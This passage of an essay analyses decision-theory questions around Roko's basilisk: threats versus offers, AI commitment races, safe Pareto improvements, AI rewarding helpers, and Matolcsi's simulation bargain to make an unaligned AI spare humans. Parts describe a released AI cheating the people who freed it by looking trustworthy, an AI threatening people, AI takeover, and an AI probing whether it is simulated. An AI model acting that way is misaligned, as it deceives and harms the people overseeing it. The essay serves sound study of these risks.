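In 2010 Yudkowsky offered his advice to ignore threats as a stopgap until someone had developed his theory further and could prove the result. No one has yet proved that an agent following a logical decision theory can never be exploited by threats. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one whose outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem, not on how she decides. They report that they couldn't construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and they say they don't yet know whether FDT is optimal, or even exactly what that would mean.

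Schwarz suspects that any definition of a fair problem on which FDT always wins would be tailored to FDT. A causal theorist, for instance, can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box. According to *Ultimatum Game*, nobody has derived a bargaining solution from first principles for two logical agents who disagree about how to divide a sum. Without one, it is hard to rule out a threatener that gains by committing itself before its target does.

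### Can a person hold such a policy?

If Alice swears never to pay but would pay if frightened enough, an accurate predictor will treat her as someone who pays. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect readers to resist the idea that a person should refuse in real life, after the letter has arrived.

People sometimes refuse at their own expense. In experiments with the ultimatum game, responders nearly always accept $5 and reject lower offers more often the smaller they are. Most proposers seem to expect this, since 85% offer at least $4. When responders know that the rules prevent the proposer from offering more than $2, they are far more likely to accept $2, so they seem to object to how the proposer chose and not just to the amount. *Ultimatum Game* compares them to agents who know that others are predicting them. Their refusals could also come from ordinary resentment, which has much the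 same effect. Schwarz points out that someone who follows CDT will refuse a blackmailer if she is proud enough to prefer bringing them both down, and that other people can foresee her pride. He would rather give an agent suitable feelings than a different decision theory.

These experiments involved only a few dollars, so they don't show that anyone could hold out against ruin or torture. But refusing Roko's AI doesn't take that kind of courage, because any punishment would come long after Alice had made her choice, when giving in could no longer help her. Until then, she only has to live as she would have if she had never heard of the threat.

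## What separates a threat from an offer, and what if the AI commits first?

Suppose a future AI develops a treatment that gives people a thousand years of healthy life, and provides it only to those who helped create the AI. Everyone else grows old and dies as people do now. The AI might be rewarding its helpers, or it might be threatening everyone else. Alice needs to know which, because Yudkowsky advised accepting good offers and refusing threats.

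Alice can't tell from the AI's wording whether it is making a threat or an offer, because "help and you'll get the treatment" and "refuse and you'll go without it" describe the same policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. The robber is making a threat because a victim who keeps her money ends up worse off than she would have been otherwise, while a patient who keeps hers does not. To apply this test to the AI, Alice has to choose what to compare the outcome with, which philosophers call the baseline.

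### What usually happens, and what ought to happen

Nozick published *Coercion* in 1969, the same year as his paper on Newcomb's problem. His baseline for telling a threat from an offer was the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

People usually die before they are a hundred, so compared with what usually happens, someone who refuses to help the AI loses nothing, and the AI is making an offer. But this comparison gives an absurd result in a case Nozick described, where a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. Since the slave is usually beaten, that proposal would also count as an offer. An AI that had tortured everybody for a year could likewise "offer" to spare anyone who obeyed it.

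This baseline also shifts too easily. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer. Conversely, the long-life AI's offer would become a threat if people came to expect any advanced AI to share such a treatment, even though the AI's behavior hadn't changed.

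If the baseline is what ought to happen, the slave owner is making a threat, because he shouldn't beat anyone. Whether the AI is making one then depends on whether it owes people the treatment. If providing each dose takes almost no resources, many would say that it does, and that it is threatening those who refuse. An AI that recognised no such duty would disagree, so the dispute over whether it was making a threat would stem from a dispute about ethics.

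The moral baseline has other awkward results. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" isn't making a threat by this standard if shooting would be justified, though Kiener, in *Coercion*, reports that many philosophers think he is coercing the gunman. In another of Nozick's cases, described in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, a dealer usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but now also demands that the addict perform some disagreeable task. Nozick thought this was a threat, even though the dealer morally should supply no drugs at all, so an addict who refuses and gets none is no worse off than he ought to be.

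To get both cases right, Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the two conflict, which is what ought to happen for the slave and what usually happens for the addict. Alice would prefer to have the treatment, so if the AI owes it to her, she is facing a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case. But then an electric company that cuts off customers who don't pay would seem to be threatening them, because they would prefer free electricity.

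Kiener also describes the philosopher David Zimmerman's proposal that an offer can be coercive if the person making it is keeping the recipient from something better. In his example, an employer offers somebody a badly paid job while preventing her from looking for work elsewhere. An AI that stopped human scientists from developing the treatment themselves would be doing much the same, even though everyone who refused its offer would live as long as people do today.

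### What the AI would do if it ignored her response

Refusing threats is supposed to work by removing the reason for making them. That suggests a baseline suited to decision theory, namely what the AI would have done if it had ignored how Alice would respond. In 1984 Parfit drew a similar line between threats and warnings. If I say I'll do something you dislike unless you do as I ask, my statement is a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both of us, and a warning if it would be worse only for you.

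Suppose Alice gains 100 from the treatment and loses 10 by helping. The AI gains 20 from her help and loses 1 by treating her. One AI might care about people and value her extra years at 5, so it would treat her whether or not she helped. Another might not care about people, so it would treat her only in return for her help.

| | AI that cares about people | AI that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI ignores how she responds | Alice 100, AI 4 | Alice 0, AI 0 |
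| Alice helps and gets the treatment | Alice 90, AI 24 | Alice 90, AI 19 |
| Alice refuses and goes without | Alice 0, AI 0 | Alice 0, AI 0 |

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong lists conditions that separate extortion from trade. In extortion, the extorter does best if the victim gives in, but would rather leave things alone than carry out the threat. The victim would rather be left alone than either give in or suffer the threatened harm. The case of the caring AI meets all these conditions. With the indifferent AI, both sides gain if Alice helps, and neither is better or worse off than before if she refuses. That is trade, although it includes a threat to walk away, as most bargaining does.

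So the more benevolent AI is the one making the threat, but the two policies look identical to Alice, and she could lose a lot by mistaking one for the other. Suppose she thinks the AI cares about people with probability q, and that either AI would correctly predict her policy and respond to it. If she helps, she gets 90 from either. If she refuses, the caring AI drops its condition and she gets 100, but the indifferent one gives her nothing. Refusing is better only when q is above 0.9. If helping reduced her payoff by 1 instead of 10, q would have to be above 0.99. So when the benefit is large and helping takes little from her, she should treat the proposal as an offer unless she is nearly certain that it isn't.

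This baseline handles some hard cases well. In *Semi open thread blackmail*, Armstrong imagines a contract to build a car for £100 that doesn't mention its colour. Black paint costs £1 and green costs £150, and the buyer much prefers black. If the maker then demanded extra money not to paint the car green, he would be within the contract, but he would be threatening something that only made sense as a way to get the extra money.

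Ordinary commerce is harder to classify. In one of Armstrong's stories, a baron rushes to buy a sandal he has no use for, because a countess owns the matching one and will pay him more for it. He buys it only to get her money, and she would rather he hadn't. Many shopkeepers also buy things only to resell them.

An agent can also try to change its own default. Armstrong's examples include a negotiator who says he would gladly compromise, but his president is crazy and needs a concession. Similarly, an AI could rewrite itself to enjoy withholding the treatment. It would then do so whether or not anyone responded, so by this baseline it would be making its helpers an offer. To rule this out, the baseline has to be what the AI would have done before the rewrite. Even that may not be far enough back. Armstrong asks about photographers who sell pictures of adulterous couples back to them. The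 photographers may not plan to catch anyone, but only those who work where such couples meet stay in business. Training could likewise leave an AI with a habit of withholding benefits because the habit had been rewarded, without the AI intending to influence anyone.

Armstrong doesn't think there is a general way to find the default. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans thought the default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought it allowed countries to station missiles on their allies' territory, as the Americans had in Turkey. He suggests that agreeing on some default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can then adjust to it. Agents who have never been in contact have no obvious way to agree on one.

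### The race to commit

Even if Alice and the AI agreed on what counts as a threat, each might gain by committing first. In a game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table shows what a driver gets.

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 5 | 2 |
| Go straight | 8 | −20 |

A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver then does best by swerving, so she gets 8 and he gets 2. But he can throw out his wheel too, and if both do it before noticing the other's move, they crash.

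Suppose a driver thinks there is a 90% chance that the other driver hasn't committed yet and will swerve if she commits first. If she throws out her steering wheel, she gets 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20, or 5.2 on average. If she keeps it, both will swerve unless he has already committed, so she gets 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2, or 4.7 on average. She therefore throws it out. If he reasons the same way at the same moment, they crash and each gets −20.

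In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that advanced AIs could get caught in commitment races. He considers agents who choose purely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. Such agents will threaten anyone who might give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each wants to commit before the others do. An AI can also bind itself more firmly than a person can, by changing its code. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and says he is now glad he couldn't make the resolution binding.

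Agents who only want to protect themselves can cause the same disaster. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing bullies. One thinks that demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war. In the earlier bargain over 15 units of a resource, each side's payoff differs by no more than 0.005 between the two rules, but an agent that punished every excess, however small, would still fight over the difference.

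### Who is first?

For Kokotajlo, who commits first depends on the order in which agents learn about each other's commitments while they are still making their own choices, not on clock time. Alice acts decades before the AI exists, but if she could read its policy in advance, the AI could still be first, because she would be the one adjusting to it.

In practice she can't. A blindfolded driver can't see whether the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, so the other driver has no reason to throw it out if he knows about the blindfold. Alice's ignorance of the AI protects her in the same way, as long as the AI knows how little she could foresee. The AI can look up what she did, and if it takes her conduct as settled and responds to it, she has in effect committed first.

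An updateless AI wouldn't treat Alice's conduct as settled, so its superior knowledge wouldn't force it to give in. The AI still wouldn't have the first move, because Alice can't yield to a commitment she can't detect. If she could predict the AI well and was also updateless, neither would have the first move, and the theory wouldn't determine which of them should adjust to the other.

Yudkowsky is suspicious of any argument in which the agent with less computing power wins. Alice's advantage from knowing less is limited, though, because it only frees her from a threat. To get something out of the AI by committing first, she would need to know how it would respond.

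### Can clever agents avoid the race?

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed. He would meet unfair demands with the graded rule from the ultimatum game, under which asking for more than a fair share never raises the asker's expected gain. Committing earlier wouldn't help the other player, because Yudkowsky would treat a demand for $6 the same way no matter when they decided on it.

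Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that people would build AIs like that. Designers might rely on standard theories under which an agent should give in, or an AI might get into a race while it was still immature. Dai had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and he wasn't sure it had a good solution even in theory. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky conceded that he had only described properties a solution should have.

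Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that an opponent could use Yudkowsky's method against him. If Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, the opponent could reject his proposals more often the further Yudkowsky's idea of fairness is from $6. This would give Yudkowsky an incentive to change his idea of fairness, just as his own rule gives the opponent an incentive to ask for less. Yudkowsky answered that he would refuse to reward such an opponent. But if the opponent is equally firm, both lose money, and it isn't clear why all superintelligent AIs should agree with Yudkowsky about which side is being unreasonable.

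Updateless choice doesn't settle this either. Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that agents face a trade-off between learning and commitment. An agent that commits early can influence others who predict it, but its policy can only be as good as its initial beliefs. If it learns first, it can correct its mistakes, but others may commit in the meantime. An AI that starts out thinking that most others will predict it and yield may commit to being stubborn, and then refuse to reconsider to avoid losing its bargaining power.

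*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) proposes a partial remedy. The agent still judges policies from its original standpoint, but revises that standpoint when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. Kokotajlo's two AIs could escape their war if neither had considered that others might define bullying differently. The proposal would help less if they had considered this and thought it unlikely.

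Kokotajlo suggests that an AI could avoid thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. Another proposal would impose a delay after every commitment, after which the agent could confirm or withdraw it in light of what others had decided. But agents might then just race to confirm first.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argued that an AI could resist acausal influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Four days later, its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim was only that the method might keep two slightly incompatible commitments from leading to disaster.

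### Making conflict less costly

Agents that can't be sure of avoiding conflict might still be able to make it less damaging. Oesterheld and Conitzer studied this possibility for people who delegate decisions to representatives, such as AIs. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to the representatives' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it is guaranteed to leave nobody worse off, however the representatives would have played the original game.

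Suppose two owners have AIs play chicken for them, with the payoffs above. The owners fit both cars with brakes that stop the cars just before a collision, so if both go straight, each owner loses 1 instead of 20. The other three outcomes don't change. The owners also tell the AIs to choose exactly as they would if the loss were still 20. If the AIs would have crashed one time in ten, the brakes save each owner 1.9 on average, and if they would never have crashed, neither owner is worse off. The owners don't have to predict how their AIs will play or agree on who should swerve.

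The instruction to play as before is essential. If the AIs took into account that the loss was only 1, then in the equilibrium where both choose at random, each would go straight 50% of the time instead of 12%. Conflict would become so much more common that the owners' average payoff would fall from 4.64 to 3.5, even though each conflict would do less harm.

Tobias Baumann, who researches how to prevent extreme suffering, proposed a version for threats called a surrogate goal. Alice could have an AI bargain for her and give it an extra goal, such as keeping a worthless file from being deleted. If the AI cared as much about protecting the file as about protecting her from torture, a threatener could get its way just as often by threatening to delete the file. If the AI didn't give in and the threatener carried out the threat, Alice would lose only the file.

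For this to work, the threatener has to believe that the new goal is real, and threatening the file mustn't be so easy that the threatener makes more threats. Alice's AI also has to respond to threats against the file exactly as it would to threats against her. Alice can't decide to dread losing a file, so the method is of little use to a person who faces Roko's AI alone. It also doesn't stop a threatener from collecting payment when Alice's AI gives in. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict involving AI, published an agenda for further work on safe Pareto improvements. One researcher in the area suggests leaving the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs and focusing for now on putting such safeguards in place before they are needed.

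### More than one stable outcome

The long-life case with the AI that cares about people has two stable outcomes, meaning that neither Alice nor the AI can do better by changing policy alone. In one, the AI treats only its helpers and Alice helps, so she gets 90 and the AI gets 24. In the other, the AI treats everyone and Alice refuses to help, so she gets 100 and the AI gets 4. If each holds out for the outcome it prefers, Alice refuses, the AI withholds the treatment, and both get nothing.

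Yudkowsky thought it obvious that agents could settle on the outcome without threats. But functional decision theory doesn't determine whose policy depends on whose. If Alice follows the theory, she could reason that the AI's policy depends on hers and refuse, while the AI could reason that her policy depends on its own and insist. When two copies play the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation stands out because their positions are symmetrical, but Alice's and the AI's positions are not.

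Which outcome occurs may have to depend on something other than rationality, such as what agents have learned to expect from one another. Kokotajlo observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. He expects AIs to develop similar norms. Dai is less hopeful, because AIs that learn from people may be no better at resisting threats than people are. Human exploiters who want their victims' labour also have to keep them alive and reasonably content, while an AI could demand that its victims build another AI that shares its goals and hand over control.

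## Might a future AI reward the people who helped it?

A future AI might reward people for helping to create it instead of punishing those who didn't. Baldwin points out in *The Power of Positive Sanctions* that someone who promises a reward for compliance can also assure people that refusing will bring neither reward nor punishment. An AI with this policy would reward its helpers and treat everyone else as it would have treated them anyway, so withholding the reward wouldn't be a threat. But it could reward its helpers only after they had helped, when it could no longer gain anything by doing so.

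### Paying after the rescue

The standard model for this problem comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver for miles stops, and Parfit, who can pay only once he is home, offers him a great reward for a lift. But Parfit can't lie without blushing, and in the story he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying would be worse for him once he is home, so he knows he would break the promise. The driver knows this too and leaves him there for the night.

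Deciding to keep the promise would get him home, but Parfit argues that nobody can decide to do something they know they won't do.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a harsher version with figures. The hitchhiker will die if the driver leaves her, which is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The driver wants $1,000 on arrival and can tell with 99% accuracy whether she would pay. Someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average, mostly because of the 1% chance that the driver misjudges her, while someone who wouldn't pay loses an average of $990,000. Being willing to pay is better as long as the driver is right at least slightly more than half the time.

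Roko's AI is like the hitchhiker, and the people who might create it are like the driver. In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes what a selfish agent would do after reaching town. If she follows causal decision theory (CDT), she keeps the money, because nothing she does now can put her back in the desert. If she follows evidential decision theory (EDT), she also keeps it, because she already knows she is in town and paying would give her no further evidence of a good outcome. The driver foresees this and would leave either agent in the desert to die.

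A follower of timeless decision theory pays because she reasons that if her decision procedure had produced "refuse", she would have died in the desert. An updateless agent pays because paying was the best policy from the start, and arriving in town doesn't change that.

The timeless agent's choice matters here because it is unclear whether her theory recommends paying in counterfactual mugging, the case that resembles punishment. *Credible Commitments* observes that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, and a promise when it succeeds. An AI that has to carry out a threat already knows that the threat didn't work on this person. If it has to keep a promise instead, it knows that she helped, and she might not have helped an AI that was going to cheat her. An AI that followed timeless decision theory might therefore reward its helpers even if it would never punish anyone.

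Yudkowsky and Soares note that the hitchhiker's choice has the same structure as the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and still take both boxes. They suspect the framing explains this, since dying in a desert is a vivid image and cheating one's rescuer seems immoral. They may be right, but if people would pay only because they feel they owe the driver, the example doesn't show that an AI without such feelings would pay.

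### How much could the AI afford to pay?

Let r be the cost to the AI of one reward. As before, B is the value of one person's help, and h0 is the chance that she helps if the AI's policy is to leave everyone alone. Let h1 now be the chance that she helps if its policy is to reward helpers. The average value of each policy, per person, is:

- leave everyone alone: h0B
- reward those who help: h1(B − r)

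Rewarding is better when:

(h1 − h0)B > h1r

The left side is the same as in the condition for punishment, but the right side counts the people who help instead of those who don't.

Suppose one person's help is worth 100 to the AI (B), and either rewards or punishments would raise the share of people who help from 10% (h0) to 12% (h1). Out of every 100 people, either policy brings in two extra helpers, whose help is worth 200. The AI must then reward 12 people or punish 88, which is six rewards or 44 punishments for each extra helper. Rewards are therefore worthwhile if the AI loses less than about 16.7 on each one, and punishments only if it loses less than about 2.3 on each. Ten of the 12 rewards go to people who would have helped anyway, but that is still much less wasteful than punishing 88 people.

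The gap arises because few people help. The table shows the results at other levels of help if either policy raises the chance of helping by two percentage points.

| Share of people who help under the policy | Most the AI can spend on each reward | Most the AI can spend on each punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2.0 |
| 12% | 16.7 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 20 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 200 |

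Once more than half of all people help, punishment becomes the cheaper policy.

The same pattern occurs in ordinary politics. Oliver's *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action* (1980) notes that an arts fund may thank its donors with a lavish party, while strikers threaten to ostracise or beat up anyone who goes to work. A reward for joining in gives a person as much reason to do so as an equally large punishment for refusing. But as more people cooperate, rewards cost the provider more and punishments cost less. Dieckmann and colleagues modelled an institution with a limited budget that rewards cooperators while they are few and switches to punishing defectors once cooperation is common. It achieved full cooperation at lower cost than an institution that used only rewards or only punishments.

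Threats have an advantage that these figures leave out. *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2005) points out that someone who can punish only once can keep making the threat to new people as long as each target complies, whereas a promise uses up a reward every time it works. This helps a threatener who approaches people one at a time and whose targets usually comply. It would do little for Roko's AI, because most people would have ignored the threat before the AI existed.

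A humane AI would have another reason to prefer rewards. It would see the victim's suffering as a further drawback of punishing someone. It would also value the recipient's enjoyment of a reward, which would offset some of the resources used and could outweigh them. But an AI that gained by making people happy would want to do so for everyone, whether or not they had helped. If people expected that, the promise of a reward would give nobody a reason to help.

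Rewarding people can be worthwhile for the AI only if each person's help is worth more to it than the resources it uses for the reward. This is a problem for one commenter's suggestion that rival AIs would compete for support by offering better terms. The commenter imagined one AI that adds a vast reward to Roko's punishment, another that offers the same terms for a contribution of one cent, and a third that drops the punishment, with people supporting whichever AI was most generous. But the AI that asks for one cent would gain by keeping its promise only if each cent was worth more to it than the vast reward it had to provide.

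Help could be worth a great deal, though. Suppose the AI would control our galaxy, which has at least 100 billion stars, and one person's help raises the probability that it exists by a trillionth. If the AI values stars in proportion to their number, her help is worth a tenth of a star. With the earlier values of h0 and h1, the AI could justify spending up to a sixtieth of a star on her reward. It could give her an enormous fortune and still gain overall, if her help depended on its policy.

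### Would people's help depend on what the AI would really do?

One LessWrong commenter argued that the AI is bound to reward the people who helped it. People would help if they had good reason to expect a reward, so the AI benefits if they do. They can have good reason only if the AI will in fact reward them, so the commenter concluded that it will. This argument shows that the AI would gain if people could foresee its policy, but it doesn't show that they can, and if they can't, the AI gains nothing by rewarding them.

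Soares gives an example in which the reward is half the universe. A group of people have an AI locked in a box and are willing to release it in exchange for half of everything it goes on to control. They study its code without fully understanding it, and judge it 50% likely to keep the bargain. They let it out because a quarter of the universe, on average, sounds better than what they would get from the next AI somebody builds.

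Much later, the AI considers whether the people who released it would have acted differently if it had been going to cheat them. They wouldn't have, because many treacherous AIs would have looked the same to them, and they would have released any of those on the same reasoning. Its release never depended on whether it would reward them, so it keeps everything and ends up with twice as much as if it had rewarded them.

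Let a be the chance that the group releases the AI if it really would pay, b the chance that they release it if it would cheat, and s the share it has promised. Paying is worth a(1 − s) to the AI and cheating is worth b, so it should pay only if:

s < (a − b)/a

The same condition for rewards applies here, with B as the whole universe. In Soares's example a equals b, so the AI gives up nothing. If a were 0.9 and b were 0.5, it would be willing to give up 44% of the universe, but not the half it had promised.

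Both probabilities have to be about this particular AI. It isn't enough that people approve of trustworthy AIs more often than treacherous ones.

Even slight insight might support a small reward. If a were 0.51 and b were 0.50, the AI would gain by giving up any share below about 2%. Soares agrees that people could get a small share more easily than a large one. But he expects an AI to be able to examine how they reached their decision, see that they were looking at the wrong parts of its code, and become almost certain that their choice hadn't depended on the AI's choice. People who help an AI before it exists are in an even weaker position, because they have no code to study.

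An AI that wanted to be free would have a strong incentive to make itself easy to understand, but an even stronger one to look trustworthy while planning to cheat. Soares doubts that people could solve this problem without making the bargain unnecessary. Anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify that it would keep its side of the bargain could probably build one that gave people good things without being offered anything.

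### Rewards with ordinary causes

An AI might reward its helpers without any acausal reasoning. Someone who buys shares in an AI company expects a profit if the company succeeds, and the courts will enforce her claim. Designers could also build an AI to reward the people who worked on it, and expect it to do so just as they expect any other machine to work as designed. They would have to get the design right, but wouldn't need to imagine how the AI would reason about their predictions. An AI that turned out to have other goals might not reward them, and no court could force it to if it was powerful enough.

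A future AI could also reward its helpers out of gratitude. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* argues that human evolution included many situations like the hitchhiker's, which favoured people who would pay even when paying brought them no further benefit. To them, paying feels like the right thing to do. A reader preferred the simpler explanation that people value honour and reciprocity. On either account, a grateful person pays without working out whether her rescuer predicted it. An AI trained on human writing might acquire a similar value, or its developers might try to instil one. But training would select for real gratitude only if the developers could distinguish it from a convincing imitation.

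A causal decision theorist could build a grateful AI while thinking that each of its payments was irrational. Parfit defends this combination of views with a story about a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so the threats no longer affect him. Parfit thinks that taking the drug is rational but that the man's actions under its influence are irrational. Similarly, someone stranded in a desert might have good reason to become trustworthy, even if keeping a promise to pay their rescuer would later be a mistake.

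A grateful AI would reward people who would have helped anyway, but an AI that gives acausal rewards only to influence people would leave those helpers out if it could identify them, because its policy made no difference to what they did. In the earlier example, it would exclude 10 of the 12 helpers, including those who helped out of pure altruism, and could give the other two up to 100 each.

Reputation is another causal reason for an AI to reward the people who helped it. If the AI would spend 5 units on rewards, and breaking its promise would lose it future deals worth 8, it should keep its promise whatever decision theory it follows. This requires that other agents know about the promise, perhaps one its developers made on its behalf, and that the AI needs something from those agents. An AI that had already taken control of everything would not have this reason to keep its promise.

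### Building a punishing AI out of fear

Designers could also build an AI to punish people. In a causal version of Roko's basilisk, people would build an AI that punishes everyone who didn't help, because each person fears that the others will build it without their help. The AI would punish people because it was designed to, even if it gained nothing by doing so. Its builders could publish the code so that people would know what it was going to do.

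Suppose a project like this needs so many people that one more or less doesn't affect whether it succeeds. Each person would lose 1 unit by helping and 100 from the punishment.

| | Too few others help | Enough others help |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | −1 | −1 |
| She refuses | 0 | −100 |

If q is the chance that enough others help, she loses 100q on average by refusing, so helping is safer for her whenever q is above 1%.

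Deciding whether to help the AI is a coordination game. As in Oliver's model of collective action, each person's best choice depends on how many others she expects to join. If she expects everyone else to help, she can't safely refuse. Everyone would prefer that nobody helped, and that outcome is also stable, unlike mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a person who expects the others to refuse has no reason to help.

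Similar reasoning could lead people to build dangerous AI without any threat of punishment. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* describes someone who sees little harm in taking a dangerous step because she believes others will take it if she doesn't. If enough people think this way, they may together build something none of them wanted.

The 1% threshold is low, but q is likely to be low too, because it measures what people expect of one another and hardly anyone expects a large group to build an AI that tortures outsiders. The LessWrong commenter who described this version saw no strong reason to expect it either. People can also keep q low, for example by publicly refusing to take part and making such projects illegal. Someone who feared that a group was building such an AI could try to stop the group, or support a rival AI that punished nobody.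 Copying the design would make sense only if she had no better way to protect herself.

### Who would count as a helper?

Some people today are trying to speed up AI, some are trying to make it safe, and some are arguing for delay. If a future AI did reward its helpers, its goals would determine which of these groups qualified.

| What the AI wants | People who sped up AI | People who made AI safe | People who argued for delay |
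|---|---|---|---|
| Something its makers never intended | Helped, unless they sped up a rival | Hindered it, if they made a humane AI more likely | Hindered it, unless the delay held back its rivals |
| What is good for people | Helped if they saved time without adding much risk | Helped | Helped if people used the extra time well |
| Whatever one company wants | Helped if they worked for that company | Helped if they kept the AI under the company's control | Hindered it, unless the delay fell on competitors |

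Even a humane AI might struggle to judge whether the people who argued for delaying AI had helped. Suppose a humane AI would end all deaths as soon as it existed, and that without one, some other AI would kill everyone. If the chance of getting a humane AI is 50%, an average of about four billion of the eight billion people alive today would survive. A ten-year delay that raised the chance to 60% would increase the average to nearly 4.5 billion, even though about 550 million people would die during the delay. A 30-year delay that raised the chance by the same amount would reduce the average to 3.6 billion, because about two billion people would die first.

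Someone hoping for a reward would have to settle questions like these to know which AI she was helping. Suppose the hope of a reward moves two people to act, and one goes to work for an AI company while the other campaigns to slow it down. Their efforts might cancel out, in which case the AI would gain nothing from its promise.

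## Could trade with other distant agents lead a hostile AI to spare people?

An AI with goals its makers never intended might kill everyone without wishing anybody harm, because it had another use for the Earth. The people facing it would have nothing to offer in exchange for their lives, but other civilisations might. If some of them build safe AI and come to control whole galaxies, they could set aside resources for hostile AIs that spare the people around them. A hostile AI that predicted this offer might accept it without any contact with those civilisations.

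Matolcsi (2024) works this idea out in detail in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, and traces it to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom discussed it briefly in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "anthropic capture" because the AI's behaviour would depend on whether it thought it was real or simulated.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi and anyone who joins him don't yet know whether their own civilisation will succeed, but they promise that if it does, they will spend a small part of its resources on simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations have to be good enough that an AI that has only just become capable of taking over the world can't tell them from reality. If no computer simulation were good enough, the simulators could let life evolve on real planets under a false sky.

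When a hostile AI takes over one of these societies, the simulators watch what it does. To earn the reward, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people alone. It must also rewrite its own code so that it never harms them and lets them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before making itself much more intelligent or testing whether it is in a simulation. If it complies, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, while an AI that breaks the rules gets, at best, a computer to run on.

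An AI that takes over the real Earth can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it is real, it loses one planet by sparing people, and if it is simulated, it gains ten. If s is the probability that it is simulated, sparing people is better when 10s > 1 − s, or s is above one in eleven. If half of all civilisations succeed and each of those runs two simulations, s is two thirds, and the AI gains an average of 6.3 planets by sparing people. After it has spread to other stars, it will probably conclude that it is real, because few simulators would bother to create so much, but by then it can no longer go back on its commitment.

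Unlike Roko's argument, this works even on an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT), because if the AI is in a simulation, sparing people causes it to receive the planets.

Matolcsi would reward an AI less if it killed people while taking over, but would still give it two planets for permanently leaving some people alive and free. He would add another ten if it improved Earth in ways that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't mind. The simulated people are a moral problem, since they would live through an AI takeover. He would prefer them to be actors from outside the simulation or imitations that don't experience anything. If that would reveal that the world was simulated, he would give the simulated people an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had existed.

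### Does the number of simulations matter?

In an exchange under Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that a hostile AI's reason to spare people doesn't depend on whether it might be in a simulation. Suppose people succeed in one world in a thousand, and every hostile AI wants as many paperclips as possible, in any world. If the AIs all spare their Earths, they give up 999 planets for each civilisation that succeeds, so that civilisation has to give them more than 999 planets to make the policy worthwhile. It could run 100 simulations and hand over ten planets in each, or run one and hand over 1,000. An AI that counts paperclips across all worlds gains the same either way, however likely it thinks it is to be simulated. If the civilisation could predict the AI's behaviour some other way, it wouldn't need simulations.

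The number of copies would matter to an AI that cared only about its own survival, and Matolcsi hoped to get more from such an AI. In his simulations, the AI would be certain to survive if it handed power to a successor that served people, have a 50% chance if it only left people alone, and have at most a 25% chance if it did neither. Soares called this a threat, because the simulators would create copies and put them at risk to influence the original, and he expected a sensible AI to ignore it. Matolcsi replied that he would make sure even an uncooperative AI was better off for having existed.

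The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that others could run simulations to influence the AI too. An AI that based its actions on how many copies of it were being run might lose everything to whoever ran the most. Matolcsi conceded that his more ambitious bargain would probably fail for this reason. He still wanted to run many simulations of the basic bargain, because the first AI to take over might not reason as neatly as Soares assumed.

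A hostile AI could also run its own simulations after it won, to reassure its earlier self that killing people was safe. Matolcsi thought it would struggle to offer more than humanity, because it would have to give up resources too. An AI that values every planet equally won't give up ten to gain one, but many people would give up ten distant planets to save everyone they know.

### What the AI would give up

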